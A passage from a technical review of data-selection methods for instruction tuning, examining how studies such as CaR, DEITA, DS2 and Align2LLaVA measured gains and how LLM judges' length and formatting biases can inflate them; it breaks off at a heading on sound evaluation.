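2. Scorers rate each example for difficulty and quality. The quality scorer depends on the task, so one checks the steps of a mathematical solution and another checks code. The two ratings, rescaled, are multiplied.
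3. Each task gets a fixed number of places, and k-means divides its examples into the same number of clusters.
4. The best example from each cluster gets a place, unless it falls below a cut-off set at the 75th percentile of the task's quality scores.
5. The highest-scoring examples left over fill any remaining places.

The cut-off deals with a weakness of simple cluster quotas, which have to take examples from every cluster, even one full of garbled text. Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and tuned five models. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the full pipeline beat both plain top-k selection and training on the whole pool. The comparison with top-k is useful because both methods used the same scores, but it doesn't show which part of the pipeline helped, since task quotas, clusters and the cut-off were all added at once.

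Mirza's team built a pool of 366,000 examples, nearly all from two types of task, and selected 25,000. Their pipeline restored the balance between tasks but brought no clear gain, while DEITA's rule made the imbalance worse. DEITA's rule avoids near-duplicates, but a large category can contain many examples that differ from one another, so the rule evidently does not ensure that every task is represented.

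Rebalancing may have failed because the other five types had too few examples to choose from. They had only about 14,000 in total, and equal shares of the subset would have required almost 18,000. Even roughly equal quotas would have meant accepting most of those examples, regardless of quality.

A much simpler way to protect variety is to choose part of the subset at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares taking only the highest-scoring examples with choosing half the subset by score and half at random. The mixture gave a lower loss on test data in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups, and the highest-scoring examples alone did better in the other two.

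### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how closely the spread of a subset matches that of the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, turn this into a number. They embed each example with the model they are about to tune, cluster the embeddings with k-means, and compare the clusters' shares. Let *P(j)* be the share of the pool in cluster *j*, *Q(j)* the share of the subset in that cluster, and *M* the average of the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

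JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(j) log [P(j) / M(j)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, so a low JSD means good coverage.

Take a made-up pool in which 50% of the examples are about finance, 30% are writing tasks and 20% are translations. A top-k subset has 80%, 20% and 0%. The averages are 65%, 25% and 10%, and the calculation goes:

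- KL(P, M) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.65) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = 0.090
- KL(Q, M) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.25) + 0 = 0.175
- JSD = ½ × 0.090 + ½ × 0.175 = 0.132

Two other subsets do better:

| Subset | Finance | Writing | Translation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.132 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.025 |
| Close to the pool | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.008 |

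Coverage here means how closely the subset resembles the pool, so taking equal shares from clusters of different sizes doesn't give perfect coverage. The selector that Pandia and colleagues built to test their idea makes as many clusters as there are places in the subset and takes one random example from each, which over-represents small clusters. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity (the one whose text the model predicts least well) from each cluster was no better than choosing at random. As with CLIVO, the ranking within clusters seems to have mattered less than the spread across them.

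The result also depends on the number of clusters. With only two clusters, almost any subset looks representative, and with very many, even a good sample leaves some clusters empty. Pandia's team therefore averaged over a range of cluster numbers and ten random starts. A subset can still match every cluster's share but leave out a small group within one of them.

They then tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and common sense, and compared each subset's divergence from the full pool with the tuned model's accuracy. They chose the subsets at random or by one of five difficulty scores, at sizes from 1% to 75% of the data. Spearman's rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 for Llama on CommonsenseQA to −0.90 for OLMo on Social IQa, so subsets that resembled the pool more closely tended to produce more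 accurate models.

These correlations probably exaggerate the importance of coverage, because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data is bound to have low divergence from the whole, and its accuracy is likely to be high because the model trains on more examples. Size alone could therefore produce a negative correlation between divergence and accuracy. Calculating the correlation separately at each size would remove this problem. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy. They also tested difficulty scores rather than scores learned from human preferences, and measured whether answers were correct rather than whether people liked them. A scorer that gives long explanations high scores could well neglect translations and other short tasks in the same way, but testing this would require measuring coverage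 in preference-selected subsets of the same size.

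## What happens when models are trained on the selected data

If a model trained on the selected subset does at least as well as one trained on the full dataset, training on the dropped examples did not help. This conclusion holds only if the two runs differ in their data alone, which is hard to arrange when one dataset is fifty times the size of the other.

### What has to be equal

At each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, often 128, and updates its weights once. An epoch is a full pass through the data. With batches of 128 and three epochs, training takes about 1,220 steps on Alpaca's 52,002 pairs but only 24 on a subset of 1,017 pairs. Researchers therefore can't match both epochs and steps when comparing the two. Matching steps would take about 150 passes through the subset, by which point the model could largely have memorised it.

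Training both models for the same number of epochs can favour either one. The model trained on the subset may stop before it has learned all it could from its examples, which favours the whole pool. But the full-data model may train for too long, and many updates on mediocre answers can erode abilities it gained in pretraining. In that case almost any small subset would look good, even a random one. Researchers can also bias the comparison by searching for the best number of epochs and learning rate (the size of each update) for their own subset while using default settings for the pool.

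Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, measured how much these choices matter. They compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, training Llama 2 7B under all 16 combinations of two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, two batch sizes and two numbers of epochs. The Alpaca examples won clearly under at least five of the combinations, and LIMA won under at least two. A team that picked one combination in advance could therefore have reported in good faith that either dataset was better.

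Training settings affected the results even when the data stayed the same. Two models trained on LIMA differed only in their settings, but one beat the other on 146 of 180 test requests and lost on 27. The weaker model's winning score was 0.34, a larger gap than the gains reported for most selectors over training on the whole pool.

The best combinations of settings used 15 epochs. Moon and colleagues list ten earlier studies that trained this model on about 1,000 examples. Seven of those used three epochs, so many published results for small subsets probably come from undertrained models. Moon's team recommend finding good settings for each dataset separately and comparing the best results. This is fair if researchers choose the settings on different requests from those used in the final comparison.

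### CaR on Alpaca

Ge and colleagues trained LLaMA models of three sizes on CaR's subset, about 2% of Alpaca, and compared them with models trained on all of Alpaca and on the AlpaGasus subset. The table shows winning scores against the reference answers that come with the test requests, averaged over four test sets:

| Model size | Whole pool (52,000) | AlpaGasus (9,000) | CaR (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
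| 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| 13B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 30B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

Ge's team report these gains over the whole pool as 29.8%, 32.7% and 33.1%. The percentages are hard to interpret because a winning score of zero means losing every comparison. The 7B model trained on the whole pool lost more comparisons than it won, by 6% of all comparisons, while the one trained on CaR's subset won more than it lost, by 22%. CaR's model scored higher than the whole-pool model on all four test sets at every size, though at 7B it lost to the reference answers on one of them, with a score of 0.81.

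Models trained on data selected by AlpaGasus did no better at 7B and 13B than models trained on the whole pool, although AlpaGasus's developers had found a clear advantage. The two evaluations used different judges and compared the models' outputs against different answers. The conflicting results show that a selector's advantage can depend on the evaluation, but they aren't a strict failure to replicate.

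Ge and colleagues trained all the models with identical settings but don't give the number of epochs. The models probably made the same number of passes over their data, because training the 30B model on the whole pool cost an estimated 56 times as much as training it on CaR's subset, close to the 51-fold difference in size. If so, CaR's models won with about a fiftieth of the updates, and more training might have improved them further. The small number of updates doesn't explain the win by itself, since a random subset of 1,017 pairs did worse than the whole pool.

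The scores barely change with model size, which is odd because a 30B model stores much more knowledge than a 7B one. Both scored 0.94 after training on Alpaca. Ge's team blame the quality of the data, which could limit large and small models to the same level. The scores may also depend more on the style of an answer than on the knowledge in it, in which case CaR's gains would be largely in style.

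### Later Llama models and a larger pool

Ge and colleagues tested whether selection still helps better pretrained models, which might learn to ignore bad examples on their own. They used LLaMA 1 7B, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each pretrained on more text than the one before, and tuned each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks contributors. The filtered subsets beat the full datasets on all three models, and low-quality examples seemed to harm LLaMA 3 more than the earlier models.

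They also combined Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA and two other collections into a pool of 181,253 pairs, selected 50,000 with CaR, and tuned LLaMA 2 7B:

| Training data | Vicuna, 80 requests | Self-Instruct, 252 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 0.338 | 1.206 |
| Whole mixture, 181,000 | 0.875 | 1.349 |
| CaR's selection, 50,000 | 1.113 | 1.500 |

CaR came first again, but it kept 28% of this pool, so the result doesn't show that 2% would have been enough. Much of the improvement over Alpaca came from adding the other collections, before any selection. Some of the remaining gain could come from choosing between collections instead of between examples. A scorer that ranked most Alpaca answers below the newer ones would produce a better subset without recognising good examples within any one collection. Taking the same number of pairs from each collection, once by score and once at random,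 would separate the two effects.

### How much of Align2LLaVA's gain comes from filtering

Huang and colleagues both filtered and rewrote their data before training. Their selector cut 158,000 machine-written examples about images to 14,000. They then asked the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, the image model they were about to train, to rewrite each remaining question and answer in its own style without changing the meaning, and to review the result. Where the review found a problem, they kept the original.

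The 7B model trained on the 14,000 rewritten examples beat the full-data model on six of eight benchmarks. It lost on MMBench and on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people. The 13B model won on five, tied on two and lost on VizWiz. Most differences were small. For example, on four benchmarks of short questions about images, the 7B model's scores differed from the full-data model's by −1.5 to +0.7 points. Its accuracy was about half a point higher on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that aren't in the picture.

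The small differences are less surprising because both models also trained on the same large collection of captions and short questions from an earlier LLaVA release, which covers much of what several of the benchmarks test. Dropping 91% of the machine-written examples shortened the 7B model's training by only about a fifth, from 7 hours to 5.5.

The largest gain was on LLaVA-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions. Results from several of the paper's experiments make it possible to trace the gain, here for the 7B model, along with the gain on MME, a test of perception:

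| Machine-written examples | LLaVA-Bench | MME |
|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 | 43.2 | 1396.9 |
| Random 14,000 | 41.6 | 1405.3 |
| 14,000 chosen by human preference | 42.9 | 1431.3 |
| The same, rewritten without review | 49.0 | 1408.8 |
| The same, rewritten and reviewed | 50.2 | 1448.0 |

On LLaVA-Bench, the model trained on data filtered by human preference scored 1.3 points higher than one trained on randomly selected data, and slightly lower than one trained on the full data. Rewriting and review added another 7.3 points. Most of the rise from 41.6 to 50.2 therefore came with the rewriting and review, although Huang's team cite that rise as evidence for the human-preference filter.

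Filtering did more on MME, adding 26 points over random selection, while rewriting with review added about 17. But rewriting without review lowered the score by more than 22 points. Either the review step matters a great deal or MME scores vary a lot from run to run, and repeated runs would show which.

Huang and colleagues don't say whether they also rewrote the random subset. If they didn't, their comparison measures the combined effect of filtering and rewriting, and the breakdown above is correct. If they did, the comparison is fair, and training on selected examples scores 8.6 points higher than training on random ones when both are rewritten. In that case, rewriting would have to help well-chosen examples much more than random ones, which is possible but would need an explanation. Training on random and selected subsets, each with and without rewriting, would measure both effects. Training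 on all 158,000 examples after rewriting them would show whether filtering is needed.

Huang's team offer a plausible explanation for why rewriting helps. Training on answers in an unfamiliar style changes how the model writes, which can damage its other abilities. Rewriting the answers in the model's own style avoids this. The earlier finding that models learn better from answers they already consider probable supports this explanation. If it is right, the gain comes from fitting the data to the model and has little to do with what the seven students preferred.

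### DEITA

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 and 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 built from popular training sets. In the most direct test against the whole pool, training on 3,000 selected examples gave about the same MT-Bench score as training on all 300,000. As they added more examples in order of selection, the score rose and then declined. They conclude that even a fairly good pool contains only a limited share of examples worth training on.

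Long training may also explain the decline. Liu's team raised the number of epochs to six because their subsets were small. If they also trained the full-pool model for six epochs, it took about 14,000 steps, which could have hurt it as much as the additional examples did.

Most of DEITA's published comparisons are with models that other teams trained on different data with different settings, so they show that the recipe is competitive but don't isolate the effect of selection. The LLaMA 13B version scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with 6,000 examples and 6.60 with 10,000, while WizardLM scored 6.35 with 70,000 and Vicuna 6.39 with 125,000. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as judge, Vicuna scored 82.1% and DEITA 78.0%. The Mistral 7B version had a much larger lead on MT-Bench, scoring 7.22 against 5.32 for a model trained on 200,000 examples, but Liu's team suspect that the released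 copy of that model was not its developers' best.

DEITA's results on knowledge tests are uneven. With LLaMA 1 13B, 10,000 selected examples averaged 64.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for 10,000 random ones. Most of the difference comes from MMLU, where the scores were 60.6 and 47.4. With LLaMA 2 13B, a better pretrained model, the MMLU scores were 55.3 with selected examples and 55.2 with random ones. The 13-point gain with LLaMA 1 needs a second run before anyone relies on it, because it did not recur with LLaMA 2.

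### DS2 on three base models

Pang and colleagues ran the basic experiment more directly. They selected 10,000 of 300,000 examples, 3.3% of the pool, trained every model for five epochs with the same settings, and averaged the results on five benchmarks. The ranges cover the three models that supplied DS2's ratings:

| Base model | Whole pool | DS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.0 | 36.6 to 38.0 |
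| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 50.6 | 51.1 to 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 60.2 to 61.4 |

The selected data clearly won on Llama 3.1, won narrowly on Mistral and at best tied on Llama 2. MMLU scores suggest a reason. Llama 2 scored 41.9 before tuning and 50.1 after training on the whole pool, but only 40.2 to 44.9 after training on DS2's subsets. Llama 3.1 already scored 64.1 before tuning, and no dataset changed that by much. Perhaps a weaker model still has something to learn from hundreds of thousands of examples, while a stronger one mainly needs to learn how to present what it knows, which takes fewer examples. This would fit Ge's finding that selection remained useful on newer Llama models.

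About four-fifths of the best Llama 3.1 gain comes from two benchmarks. The score rose from 42.0 to 50.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from 61.0 to 67.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pang's team used only 200 of the GSM8K problems, so the gain there is 13 more correct answers and could be partly luck.

Llama 3.1 averaged 50.2 when trained on LIMA's 1,000 human-curated examples, and 49.3, 51.2 or 54.8 when trained on 1,000 examples selected by DS2, depending on the rating model. The highest figure came from GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and nearly all of its lead over LIMA comes from the multilingual test TyDiQA, where DS2 scored 60.5 and LIMA 38.3. Without TyDiQA, the averages are 53.4 for DS2 and 53.2 for LIMA. TyDiQA answers are short and come from a passage, while LIMA consists mostly of long prose answers, so LIMA may teach the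 wrong format for this test. With ratings from the other two models, DS2's score on TruthfulQA fell to 4.4 and 14.3, compared with 32.1 for LIMA.

The training settings may also have put LIMA at a disadvantage. Its developers trained for up to 15 epochs, while Pang's team trained for five. The team used the same settings for DS2's 1,000-example subset, but Moon's experiments show that two datasets can respond differently to the same settings. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to LIMA's own test requests, the model trained on LIMA beat the one trained on 1,000 DS2 examples but lost to the one trained on 10,000. Pang and colleagues reasonably attribute the first result to the similarity between LIMA's training and test requests. The second result comes from datasets of different sizes.

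### Why selection can fail on a clean pool

On Alpaca-GPT4, as noted earlier, CaR's subset trained a worse model than the full dataset did. A simple model shows how this can happen to a scorer that is no worse than before. Suppose that each score is the example's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. In a noisy pool, quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1. In a clean pool, where nearly every answer is good, it varies by only 0.3. If both are normally distributed, keeping the top 2% gives these results:

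| | Noisy pool | Clean pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 59% |
| Rise in average quality | 1.71 | 0.21 |

Quality varies about a third as much in the clean pool, but the gain in quality from selection is only about an eighth as large. The gain shrinks more than the variation because errors make up more of each score, so the scorer identifies the better examples less reliably. The selector still discards 98% of the examples. Training on the full dataset works better once the loss of variety and practice outweighs the small gain in quality.

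CaR's scorer probably had a further problem, because it may score all fluent, detailed GPT-4 answers like expert rewrites. Ratings on a fixed scale also can't separate pairs that all get the top score. The Qwen judges, for example, gave full marks to roughly nine in ten pairs, so a selector using their ratings would have had to pick its top 2% from among those.

DEITA shows a milder version of the effect, with the benefit of selection about half as large in a better pool. Choosing 6,000 examples with its quality scorer beat random selection on MT-Bench by 0.74 points in a noisy pool and by 0.35 in the better pool of 300,000 examples.

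### Tests from 2026

A more recent experiment got the opposite result to CaR's on the same clean pool. Han and Huang selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 with five different methods, including DEITA and their own, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, which are small models from 2024 but newer than most of those above. All five subsets beat the full dataset in pairwise judging, with winning scores of 1.08 to 1.22 on Llama and 1.10 to 1.26 on Mistral. DEITA, the only method with a learned quality scorer, gained least on both models. The methods that measure how an example affects a model's predictions did better, perhaps because they can still distinguish examples when all the answers are well written.

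The share of data kept may also help explain the conflict with CaR. In Han and Huang's experiments on Llama, performance rose steeply as that share grew from 5% to 10% of the pool, and peaked at 15%. If Ge's team kept only about 2% of Alpaca-GPT4, as they did with Alpaca, they may have kept too little.

Selection may not have caused these gains. Mistral solved 18.7% of the GSM8K problems after training on the full dataset, and 26.8% to 28.5% after training on each of the five selected subsets. Methods with quite different criteria scored within two points of each other. Perhaps the long training run on the full dataset damaged the model, and any tenth of the data would have avoided that. Han and Huang can't rule this out because they included a random subset only in a separate medical test.

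The results on the second pool, WizardLM, suggest that relying on preference alone is risky. After an initial clean-up, all five methods again beat the full dataset in pairwise judging. But on GSM8K the full dataset scored higher than all five, with 55.4% against at most 52.8% on Llama and 32.4% against at most 29.4% on Mistral. WizardLM contains many multi-step problems, and training on more of them evidently helped. In the medical test, training on 30% of the data beat training on the full dataset in three of six comparisons, but lost by six points on medical MMLU questions with Llama.

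A pool of well-written examples can also vary in factual support. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) studied biomedical articles paired with their abstracts, which researchers commonly use to train summarisation models. The abstracts are professional prose, so a fluency scorer would probably rate them similarly. The team measured how well each article supported the claims in its abstract, and found considerable variation across 10,000 pairs. Models trained on the best-supported abstracts did better than models trained on random subsets of the same size, and on measures of factual accuracy they could match or beat models trained on larger random subsets.

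This criterion is more specific than general human preference, but automatic measures of it still often disagree. Two of the four that Paraskevopoulou and colleagues used, AlignScore and SummaC, had a rank correlation of only 0.07. The team also used the same four measures to evaluate the trained models' summaries, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to write summaries that score well on them.

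## How LLM judges and human raters compare the models

Many of the reported gains for selectors are measured by pairwise judging, so they depend on the judges and the rules they follow.

### From two answers to a winning score

Ge and colleagues used a typical procedure to compare CaR's models with others:

1. Each model answers every test request once.
2. The judge reads the request and both answers, then picks a winner or declares a tie.
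3. The judge reads the same answers in the opposite order, because language models can favour an answer for its position.
4. A model wins the request if it wins twice, or wins once and ties once. It loses if it loses twice, or loses once and ties once. Anything else is a tie.
5. The winning score sums up the results, with 1 meaning parity.

Swapping the order of the answers prevents false wins but can also hide real wins. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce only ties and a score of 1, however different the models were. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this trade-off for five judges with a stricter rule that counts any disagreement between the two readings as a tie. On 400 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench, the rule raised agreement with human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially more appealing, it lowered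 agreement by 1.5 to 11 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

Most of CaR's published scores come from PandaLM, an open judge model trained on 300,000 samples produced with GPT-3.5. Ge's team used GPT-4 and human experts for a few key comparisons.

### CaR's three experts

Three language experts compared two 30B models' answers to the 80 Vicuna requests. One model was trained on CaR's subset and the other on all of Alpaca. CaR's model won 52 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 20, for a winning score of 1 + (52 − 8)/80 = 1.55.

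If each win counts as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1, the average is 0.55 and the variance is 60/80 − 0.55² = 0.4475. The standard error is √(0.4475/80) = 0.075, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.70 for the average, or 1.40 to 1.70 on the scale where 1 means equal wins and losses. CaR's lead is much too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test. The interval doesn't account for how the result might change with different experts or a second training run.

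The results for individual categories are much less certain:

| Category | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Role play | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Common sense | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimation | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Coding | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generic | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that CaR's model did at least as well as Alpaca's in every category. The coding score of 1.0 has a margin of error of about 0.7, so either model could be much better at coding. The same formula gives a margin of zero for mathematics, but only because all three results were ties, and the formula doesn't work when every result is the same. If CaR's model really won 60% of mathematics requests and tied the rest, three ties in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

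Both models got all three mathematics problems wrong, and the experts scored each as a tie. Asked for *f*(2) when *f*(*x*) = 5*x*³ − 2*x* + 3, CaR's model wrote out the steps and arrived at 44, while Alpaca's model answered only 3. The correct value is 39. A judge that gave credit for visible working might have awarded CaR's model three more wins.

GPT-4 compared the same two models on the same requests and gave CaR's model 28 wins, 8 losses and 44 ties, a score of 1.25. The experts gave it the same number of losses, but 24 more wins and 24 fewer ties. The order-swapping rule may explain part of this difference, and the experts' criteria may explain some of the rest. Their list of faults included missing explanations, "lack of richness" and a lack of emotional feedback. These criteria are close to the scale behind CaR's training labels, although redundancy was also on the list of faults.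 Ge's team don't say whether any of the three experts were among the professionals whose rewrites trained the scorer, how often the three agreed, or how their verdicts were combined.

Of the four test sets, the Vicuna requests were also where GPT-4 most favoured CaR's 30B model. The model scored 1.22, 1.16 and 1.09 on the other three. People might well have preferred it on those too, but probably by less.

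### Align2LLaVA's seven raters

Huang and colleagues took 50 images from each of two photograph collections, MSCOCO and Flickr30K. GPT-4 wrote questions about the images, and the researchers refined them by hand. Seven people independently compared Align2LLaVA's answers with those of the full-data model and preferred Align2LLaVA's overall.

Seven computer science students had also labelled the data that trained the selector. Huang's team don't say whether the same seven people rated the models' answers. If they did, they had already practised rewarding exhaustive detail and step-by-step reasoning, and the result mainly shows that the model learned to satisfy the people whose labels shaped its training data. Ratings from seven new people would be better evidence, especially if they had never read the labelling guidelines. The team also don't say whether the raters knew which model had written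 which answer.

The Flickr30K half is the more independent test because the training images came from MSCOCO. But neither half isolates the filter's effect, because Align2LLaVA's training answers were both filtered and rewritten. The raters may have been responding to the style introduced by the rewriting.

### When the selector and the judge share a taste

A selector that has learned the labellers' preference for length keeps long examples, and the model trained on them writes long answers. If the judge also favours length, the model's win rate rises even if its answers are no more useful than before. The same can happen with detail, formatting or the style of a particular model family. The evaluation is then circular, because the judge rewards the same quality that the selector used to choose the data.

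The risk is greatest when one model both selects the data and judges the results, as GPT-4 did in the ProDS experiments on Alpaca. AlpaGasus used two OpenAI models, ChatGPT to select and GPT-4 to judge. CaR's scorer learned from human rewrites, so it is less likely to favor the style of the judge's model family, but the scorer and judge could still both favor detail. CaR's prompt told GPT-4 not to be influenced by length but also to consider depth and level of detail, which are hard to separate from length.

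*Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much judges favour models trained on data from a related model. The average bias was 8.9% when the judge and the data generator belonged to the same model series, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series. It reached 19.3% in one experiment where the data generator was derived from the judge and the instructions were the same. These experiments concern which model wrote the training answers, whereas a selector only chooses among existing answers, so the bias when a selector and judge share a family is probably smaller, though not necessarily zero.

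### Length and format bias

Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's preference for length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split a test set of human preferences by whether people had chosen the longer answer, as they had in 58% of cases:

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% |
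| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the standard Gemma model did worse than guessing. The correction made both models' accuracy far more balanced between cases where people preferred the shorter answer and cases where they preferred the longer one, yet the Qwen model's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The accuracy figures for the CaR and Align2LLaVA scorers are not broken down this way, so those scorers could have a similar imbalance.

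Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. The average Alpaca answer, at 44 words, falls in the steep part. If other reward models behave the same way, length bias would matter more for filtering Alpaca than a pool of long answers.

For LLM judges, two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length. Soumik instead built pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, and other pairs that differed only in whether the text used markdown (headings, bullet points and so on). An unbiased judge should declare a tie in both cases. Soumik's bias measure is the share of wins minus the share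 of losses, so adding 1 turns it into a winning score. All five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman's 21:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman) | Winning score for padding (Soumik) | Winning score for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
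| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | 0.88 | 1.68 |

Padding alone can therefore produce a score as high as many reported for selectors, and markdown can produce a higher one. The padding results come from only 50 pairs, so the slight preferences of GPT-4o and Claude for shorter answers could be due to chance, but the larger effects are not.

Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of length, which in ordinary pairs like Norman's is mixed up with many other differences. Norman's near-zero correlations are still surprising, because longer answers are often better and a good judge should prefer them somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt, and they don't claim that the bias has gone. Soumik's result is probably more relevant to testing a selector, since a selector can change the length of a model's answers without improving their content.

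To test whether markdown is simply easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced their bias toward markdown but didn't remove it. Using plain formatting for both answers would be a simpler fix.

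Judges of image models can also mistake detail for accuracy. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges were right more than 65% of the time on a dataset where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. This matters for selectors such as Align2LLaVA, whose labels rewarded detail.

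### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval, which has 805 requests, offers a length-controlled win rate. To calculate it, AlpacaEval fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then estimates how often each model would have won if the answers had been equally long. In one of Zhao's experiments, a reward model picked the best of eight answers from a Qwen model, and GPT-4 compared these picks with the Qwen model's ordinary answers. The picks won 73.8% of the time before the length correction and 68.3% after it, so length accounted for about a quarter of their lead over 50%.

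This adjustment is useful, but it does not correct biases towards markdown or a confident tone. It can also take away credit that a longer answer deserves. Zhao's team acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer more detail.

Removing a length bias from the scorer itself can cause a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3B Llama model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length and ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. From no penalty to the highest one, the results changed as follows:

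| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

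Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, so researchers have to examine what the trained model writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Filtering probably puts less optimisation pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, so the effect may be weaker for selectors. But a selector that penalises length could still favour short, overconfident answers.

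### Tests with checkable answers

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so grading them doesn't depend on a judge's taste. IFEval applies the same idea to instructions, using about 500 requests with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Sounding thorough isn't enough to pass, but an answer that meets the requirements will pass even if nobody would find it helpful.

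*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared IFEval with AlpacaEval as part of a larger study of whether selectors beat simple baselines. The study tuned LLaMA 7B on subsets that several selectors chose from four pools. For small subsets, AlpacaEval win rate and IFEval accuracy were only weakly related. For larger subsets, selectors that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. The win rates were length-controlled, so response length alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. Four methods and four pools give only about 16 points at each subset size, so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain.

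A third test, LLMBar, gave a different result from the other two. It was used to check whether a tuned model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, and training on the full pool beat training on any selected subset. Recognising a good answer is a different skill from writing one, so this doesn't refute the other results, but a team that reported only one of the three tests could have reached a very different conclusion about filtering depending on which test it chose.

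*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split on a larger collection of benchmarks, where LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction following. At the instruction-tuning stage, more data and more varied prompts did the most to improve the measured results, which raises doubts about a method that discards most of the pool.

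Newer results are mixed. In Han and Huang's WizardLM experiments, selection won in pairwise judging but lost on school mathematics. When Zhao's team trained Qwen models with four reward models, the four ranked in the same order on length-controlled win rate and IFEval score. With Gemma models, only the top-ranked one was the same on both tests. The IFEval scores differed by at most about 2.5 points, or a dozen requests, so much of the ordering could be luck.

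Judges also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Of Norman's 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer. A judge can therefore predict what people like fairly well and still be poor at noticing mistakes.

### What a sound evaluation includes

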